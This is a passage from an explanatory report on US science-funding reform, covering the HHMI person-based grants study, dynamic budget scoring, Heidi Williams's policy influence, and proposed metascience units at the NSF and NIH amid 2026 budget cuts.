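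The best-known evidence comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder that chooses scientists rather than projects. In the 1990s it usually appointed them for five years, reviewed them leniently the first time, and gave those it dropped two more years of support. *Incentives and Creativity*, a 2009 working paper by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso that was published in a journal in 2011, compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who relied mainly on grants from the NIH and other funders.

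HHMI's scientists were already more successful, so the economists first estimated each person's probability *p* of winning an appointment, using their past papers, NIH funding, field and other characteristics. They dropped 49 people who had no good match in the other group. They then weighted each remaining prize winner in proportion to

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

so that a prize winner with a 50 percent chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10 percent chance. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

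By this measure, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent and nearly doubled the number in the most-cited 1 percent. The gap opened only after four or five years. HHMI's scientists also published about 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. This is some of the study's best evidence that the appointments themselves had an effect, because merely picking better scientists would not obviously lead to more such papers.

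But the weighting can correct only for differences the economists could measure. HHMI's judges also studied each candidate's plans, and may have recognised people who were about to try something bold anyway. Nintil, a science blog, pointed out that HHMI's scientists averaged 2.3 times as many top-cited papers as the prize winners before HHMI appointed them, and 2.65 times as many over their whole careers, which suggests that most of the difference existed before the appointments.

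That comparison understates the change because the career totals include the earlier papers. Excluding those papers from the count, HHMI's scientists published about three times as many top-cited papers as the prize winners, so the ratio rose by about 30 percent, far less than the near-doubling in the adjusted results. Neither figure is conclusive, but the size of the effect clearly depends heavily on the adjustment.

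Even if HHMI did cause the improvement, the freedom it gave its scientists may not be the reason. They also got more money, more time and better feedback. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledged that HHMI scientists published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees, and doubted that HHMI's approach would be easy to extend beyond a small elite. A public agency may also find it easier to defend a grant for a project than a grant for a person.

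Two of the trials that Azoulay proposed in 2023 would help separate these causes. The NIH could extend randomly chosen R01 grants by one to five years. It could excuse another random group of scientists from annual progress reports and encourage them to follow their research wherever it leads. The second trial would cost little and give scientists more freedom without changing their funding. The HHMI study is a good reason to run such trials, but it is weak evidence for moving a large share of the NIH's budget.

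Congress has so far only directed the NIH, in the 2024 spending law, to convene an expert panel on wider use of the R35 and to plan how to measure the effects. At the time, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences used the R35 more than four times as often as the rest of the NIH combined, according to the Good Science Project.

### Dynamic scoring

Williams also wanted to change how Congress estimates the cost of innovation policy. For major proposals, Congress relies on official estimates called "scores." The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates spending, and the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimate revenue, usually over ten years. A conventional score includes many changes in behaviour, such as more people getting vaccinated if the government subsidises flu vaccines, but the size of the economy is held fixed. A dynamic score also includes effects on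 employment, investment and productivity, and the resulting changes in tax revenue.

In *A serious case for dynamic scoring*, which IFP republished in September 2023, Williams and Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the CBO, argued that the conventional scoring method makes innovation policy look too expensive. Their main example was a proposal to give more green cards to immigrants with advanced degrees in science and engineering. Officials estimated that it would cost $3.1 billion over ten years. The estimate included the public benefits that the immigrants would receive, but not the taxes they would pay on their generally high wages. Such proposals are easy to drop when lawmakers have to cut a bill's cost.

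Elmendorf and Williams didn't blame the officials, who were following Congress's rules. They wanted Congress to request dynamic scores where the two methods are likely to give different results. For immigration, they also suggested a simpler step that officials had taken before, which was to count the additional people, jobs and taxable pay but leave out harder questions about productivity.

Budget experts have good reasons to be cautious, which *Dynamic Scoring* (Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams, 2024) examines in detail. The CBO publishes about 700 estimates a year, and the two offices provide thousands more in private, so they have little time for complex modelling. A bill's economic effects can also be very uncertain. When the CBO studied three ways to cut food stamps, it could not tell without detailed work whether some of them would make people work more or less. Most bills barely affect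 the economy, and more complicated estimates could be harder to explain and expose officials to political pressure.

The three economists accepted that dynamic scores would take longer, but they pointed out that conventional estimates are uncertain too. Leaving an effect out means assuming it is zero, which is sometimes clearly wrong. An effect that is tiny for the economy can be large compared with the cost of a bill. The House of Representatives already requires dynamic scores where practicable, but only for bills that change the budget by at least 0.25 percent of GDP in some year, or that its leaders designate as major. The GDP threshold is roughly $70 billion to $100 billion, while the green-card proposal would have cost about $0.3 billion a year.

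Their case is strongest for immigration, since counting the taxes of extra workers requires few assumptions. It is weaker for research spending. Elmendorf and Williams cited a study in which federal research during the space race raised economic output within ten years, but many discoveries take longer, and a ten-year dynamic score would miss their effects too. The 2024 paper conceded that some areas have too little research for a credible estimate. Congress had not made the change by then, and official scores were still almost entirely conventional.

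### How researchers gain influence

Williams and her allies also asked why research on science funding so rarely changes it. In the *Nature* comment *To speed scientific progress, understand how science policy works*, Clancy, Correa and colleagues (2023) blamed a lack of contact between researchers and officials. Williams, Niehaus and Watney were among the six authors. They gave the example of a 2007 paper on the growing role of teams in science. It had been cited more than 3,700 times but left open what a university should do about tenure, which still rewards individuals. By contrast, some funders had privately told Clancy and colleagues that the HHMI study led them to make more person-based grants, though readers cannot check this.

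They recommended that academics spend time in government, where they can learn which questions officials need to answer. By May 2023 Williams was doing this herself, working part-time and unpaid at the NIH on an IPA assignment. She was therefore proposing reforms to an agency where she worked and which helped fund her research through a grant to the NBER. She disclosed both connections in the Brookings collection.

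Williams advised the NSF from outside the agency, leading a study group of academics, practitioners and agency staff with the economists Jorge Guzman and Scott Stern. The NSF funded the group through the NBER. The group advised on how to design Regional Innovation Engines, a programme in the NSF's technology directorate that supports innovation in particular parts of the country, and how to measure its results. According to the NSF, Congress has charged the directorate with experimenting rigorously, which makes it a natural partner for economists who want to run trials.

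Agency staff had told IFP and the Federation of American Scientists that they wanted outside advice but had little time to look for it, so in 2022 the two think tanks set up the Metascience Working Group. The group matches academics with agencies that need their expertise, and can refer agencies to SfPI if they want a randomized trial.

Clancy and colleagues also wanted universities to give more credit for practical work. Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan did such work as doctoral students, spending six months evaluating a federal programme for small businesses. Their evaluation informed testimony to Congress and later led to several academic papers. Other young researchers may get no papers from practical work, which is a serious risk for anyone without tenure.

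Williams's best-documented work for Congress is her advice to the CBO, where she was a visiting scholar while writing the 2024 paper on dynamic scoring. None of her five publications listed by the Institute for Progress is testimony at a hearing. Two requests in Congress's 2024 spending law closely match what she had proposed: one for a team to run experiments and one for advice on expanding the R35. But the Senate committee had written both in 2023, and the Good Science Project and others wanted similar reforms, so it is unclear how much she influenced the requests.

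## 2024 to 2026: research units inside the agencies

Williams explained her agenda to a general audience in the first episode of *Metascience 101*, a podcast series that IFP released a year after recording it. Although she is an academic, she thought that much of the easiest progress would come from "bread-and-butter process improvements." Her main example was again delay in funding. During the covid pandemic, the NIH's RADx programme got grants out in about eight weeks. She concluded that the NIH could move faster in normal times if it made speed a higher priority, though a programme with one urgent purpose is easier to speed up than a whole agency.

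She also discussed how the NIH steers scientists towards neglected topics, often by inviting proposals on a topic such as Alzheimer's disease. Kyle Myers had found that it takes a lot of money to get established scientists to change direction. Williams suggested offering fellowships to doctoral students and recent graduates who haven't chosen a specialty yet. Fellowships may well be cheaper, but Myers's result doesn't show that, and newcomers need years of training before they can lead projects.

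Her third example was DARPA, the military research agency that lets individual program managers choose and shape projects. People tend to judge DARPA by its greatest successes, such as its early support for mRNA vaccines. Williams accepted that a few successes can justify a whole portfolio. But Congress has created a similar agency for health, ARPA-H, and she thought nobody had a clear idea of which projects should go to ARPA-H and which to the NIH.

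Answering such questions takes cooperation from the agencies. IFP has a partnership with the NSF to test new ways of funding research, including golden tickets, but it is unclear how far the experiment has got. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), a report to the president, that the NSF's technology directorate had begun piloting golden tickets. He cited a *Nature* news story from 2023, when the pilot was still a plan, and gave no results. The NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists golden tickets among the things a proposed new office would try.

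### A team with the power to run experiments

IFP had recommended such an office in December 2025, when the White House asked for ideas on improving American science. In its *RFI Response* (2025), IFP proposed that the NSF, the NIH and the Department of Energy each set up a metascience unit to run experiments on the agency's funding methods and analyse its internal data. Each unit would have 5 to 10 researchers and sit in the office of the agency's leader, so that no single programme could control it.

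The unit would also have the power to make programmes take part in experiments. If it relied on volunteers, it might learn only what works in programmes that are already keen on change.

IFP detailed the proposal in *Science Agencies Need Metascience Units* (2026). Career civil servants would provide continuity, while economists on IPA assignments would bring in new ideas. The unit would help build testing into the software that handles proposals, so that later experiments cost less. It could also pay for the control group in some trials, so that programmes don't have to spend their own money on evidence.

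Much of the unit's early work would be organising the agency's records, especially those on rejected applications. It would also track how long decisions take and how much staff time each award requires. IFP put the possible gain at $10 billion a year, or 5 percent of the nearly $200 billion the government spends annually on research and development. The 5 percent is only an illustration, since no trial has measured what a unit would achieve.

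IFP suggested experiments on most of the ideas Williams had promoted, such as fast grants and person-based grants. To study golden tickets, a unit could start with old review scores and work out which applications would have won if one enthusiastic reviewer's support had been enough. IFP also wanted to test multi-stage review, in which applicants first send a brief concept note and only those the agency invites write a full proposal. This would save a lot of work, but an unusual idea may look weak in a short note. An agency could measure this problem by inviting a few rejected applicants, chosen at random, to submit full proposals anyway.

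The newest suggestion is to test AI tools in "uplift" studies, in which some reviewers or staff do a task with a tool, others do it without, and the agency compares the results. IFP suggested trying tools that help score proposals, match them with reviewers, or extract their main features so that the agency can see what it is funding. UK Research and Innovation, the British government's main research funder, has already begun studying AI as an aid to grant review.

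Staff can check fairly easily whether a tool has matched a proposal with a suitable reviewer. Scoring proposals is harder to test because nobody knows a new proposal's true quality. An agency could use old proposals whose results it knows, but the AI model's training data may include the papers that came out of them, which would make its predictions look better than they are. The agency would also know the results only for proposals that won funding. Using new proposals avoids the training data problem, but the agency has to wait years to see which reviewers were right.

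### Britain's unit

Britain launched its Metascience Unit in 2024 as part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). In its first year the unit reported on distributed peer review, lotteries for some awards, and how consistently reviewers judge proposals. One pilot sped up grant decisions by three months, according to IFP. This may be the distributed peer review trial in which UKRI more than halved its review time. The three-month figure does not measure the quality of the funded projects.

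The British unit also gives grants to outside researchers who study science. IFP advised American agencies not to copy this, because managing grants would distract a small team from helping its own agency make decisions. That advice is reasonable as long as someone else pays for outside research. Academics can criticise an agency more freely than its employees can, and can study questions its leaders would rather avoid.

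### What the agencies have done

In April 2026 the NSF asked Congress to fund a metascience unit, which it described as a "dedicated office" that would work across the agency. In the same request, it planned to close its directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, which has traditionally awarded the agency's grants for outside research on science. The directorate's staff and some of its continuing grants would move to other parts of the NSF.

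The president's 2027 budget request would cut the NSF's regular budget from about $8.75 billion to just under $4 billion. Congress largely rejected similar cuts for 2026, according to *President's FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies. For 2027, a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, a 20 percent cut, FABBS reported in *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). In early December 2026, the government was still running on a stopgap spending law.

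The NIH is setting up an Office of Research Economics, Planning, and Analysis (OREPA), which will conduct economic research and help researchers replicate earlier studies. Kratsios wrote in July 2026 that the NIH had already created a metascience office, presumably meaning OREPA, but two days later IFP wrote that the agency was still launching it. IFP expected OREPA to do only part of a metascience unit's work. With enough authority, it could organise experiments across the NIH's 27 institutes and centers. Myers had proposed a chief economist for the same purpose.

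The White House has adopted almost all of IFP's proposal. Kratsios recommended that every federal science agency have a metascience unit that reports directly to the agency's head and can compel programmes to take part in experiments. He closely followed the wording of IFP's reply from seven months earlier in his description of the staff and in his example of an experiment, in which the NIH would randomize which study sections use golden tickets.

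Kratsios also cited Williams at least twice, once on how often reviewers disagree and once on fast grants. These citations are much clearer evidence of influence than the 2024 spending law, although the plan for the units came from IFP as an institution.

The instructions to agencies are weaker than the recommendation. In an annex on research priorities for 2028, the White House told agencies to "assess whether to establish" metascience capabilities "where appropriate." An agency could arguably comply by deciding that it doesn't need a unit. Agencies with at least $3 billion a year for research and development had 90 days to submit a plan for carrying out this instruction and other guidance.

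Kratsios also treated as settled some questions that the units are supposed to study. He wrote that a private programme had shown that funders can decide in 48 hours "without any significant sacrifice to scientific quality," but this remains unproven. The annex encourages agencies to make more fast grants without waiting for a trial. If they do so everywhere at once, they will have no comparison group. A staggered start, like Progresa's in Mexico, would give them one.

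The annex also recommends more grants that last at least five years, with all the money set aside in the first year. This would protect scientists from later budget cuts, but it is expensive at first. Suppose an agency can pay for 500 grant-years each year, and uses them to start 100 five-year grants and continue 400 older ones. If it switches to setting aside all five years' money for each new grant, the older grants still take 400 grant-years, and the remaining 100 pay for only 20 new grants. As the older grants end, the number of new ones rises by 20 a year and returns to 100 in the fifth year. By then the agency has made 200 fewer awards than it otherwise would have. The effect would be smaller if only some grants changed, as the annex proposes.

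### Reform during the cuts

By April 2026 the NIH had made about 10,000 awards that year, down from around 18,000 by the same point in earlier years, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). The NSF was also behind in every directorate. Both agencies were making awards even more slowly than in fiscal 2025, when the government cancelled thousands of grants. Science agencies are also short of staff, which is one reason IFP thought existing employees couldn't take on metascience research.

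Fewer awards mean smaller trials, which can detect only larger effects. The disruption also makes most before-and-after comparisons unreliable, because much else changed in 2025 and 2026 besides any particular reform. Randomized trials largely avoid this second problem, since both groups face the same disruption.

A more serious objection is that talk of reform may make the cuts easier to defend. The administration asked for the metascience office in the same budget that would cut the NSF by 54 percent, as Zhang (2026) reported for the American Institute of Physics. If a unit made the NSF's 2026 budget 5 percent more effective, the gain would be worth about $440 million a year. The proposed cut is $4.8 billion, about 11 times as much. To make up for it, the NSF would need to get 2.2 times as much science out of each remaining dollar. It would need a smaller gain if it cut only its least promising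 projects, but no trial of a funding method has shown a gain close to that large.

Reform that weakens outside review could also make political control easier. Kratsios used research on the weaknesses of peer review to argue for giving program officers more discretion. In a well-run agency, this might lead to bolder choices. But the administration has also proposed that political appointees check grants, and according to FABBS, the NSF had lost its overseer, the National Science Board, by May 2026.

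Some details of the White House annex add to this concern. The annex describes golden tickets as a tool for "individual agency technical reviewers," which could mean government employees rather than outside scientists. It would also let agencies withdraw money from long grants after periodic reviews. Funders need a way to stop failing projects, but scientists who have just seen thousands of grants cancelled may not feel secure enough to take risks.

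Supporters of metascience units can reply that the idea predates the cuts, and that Congress can fund a metascience office while rejecting the cuts. Myers proposed a chief economist for the NIH in 2023, the Senate committee took up the idea of an experiments team the same year, and Britain launched its unit in 2024. The administration had also sought similar cuts a year before it asked for a metascience office, so it didn't need metascience to justify them.

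A person can want agencies to be better run without wanting them to be smaller. In *Metascience 101*, which IFP recorded before the cuts, Williams said that the available estimates suggest the country should spend a lot more on research. Companies invest too little because much of the benefit of new knowledge goes to other people.

These replies show that metascience didn't cause the cuts, but political control is still a danger. The danger depends on what the units are allowed to study and publish. Both IFP and Kratsios want the units to publish their findings, and IFP wants them to be apolitical. An independent unit should also be able to study the administration's own policies, for example by testing whether checks by political appointees delay grants or change which proposals are funded.

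### Lessons from federal evaluation offices

The government has tried to build research teams inside agencies before. After the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, agencies appointed evaluation officers and drew up lists of questions about whether their programmes worked. A former leader of the evidence team at the White House budget office described the results in *What the Metascience Community Should Learn From the Federal Evidence Movement*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), IFP's partner in the Metascience Working Group.

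The former official thought the law had made it normal for agencies to ask whether their programmes worked. But studies routinely finished too late to affect the budget. Agencies sometimes wrote research plans because Congress required them, when no programme staff were waiting for the answers. Many evaluation officers had two or three jobs, often with no staff or protected budget, and many political leaders didn't want to learn that their ideas had failed. The evidence team at the budget office no longer exists.

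IFP accepted much of this criticism. It blamed the evaluation offices' troubles partly on paperwork and wanted agencies to keep metascience units separate from those offices. Placing the units in the leader's office should also bring them closer to decisions. But if the units can compel programmes to take part, unwilling program officers may supply the data and then ignore the results. The former official recommended designing studies with program officers from the start, and Kratsios suggested giving each unit money to pass on to those who take part. An agency could do both and compel programmes to take part only when too few volunteer.

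A unit that depends on an agency's leader is also vulnerable when the leader changes. FAS warned that agencies might set up units quickly, without protected budgets, and confine them to "politically convenient questions." IFP called for stable funding, but no metascience law like the 2018 act is under serious discussion. Without such a law, a new director could close a unit before its longest trials finish. Congress could reduce the risk by giving each unit its own budget line and requiring it to publish its results.

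The units will also have to weigh quick answers against important ones. Officials need evidence in time for the next budget, so a new unit will be tempted to study only speed and paperwork. Starting there is sensible and fits Williams's advice about process improvements, but the unit could also begin one long trial of research quality in its first year and publish quicker studies while it waits for the results. Before each trial, the agency could state what result would lead it to change its methods, which would make an unwelcome finding harder to ignore.
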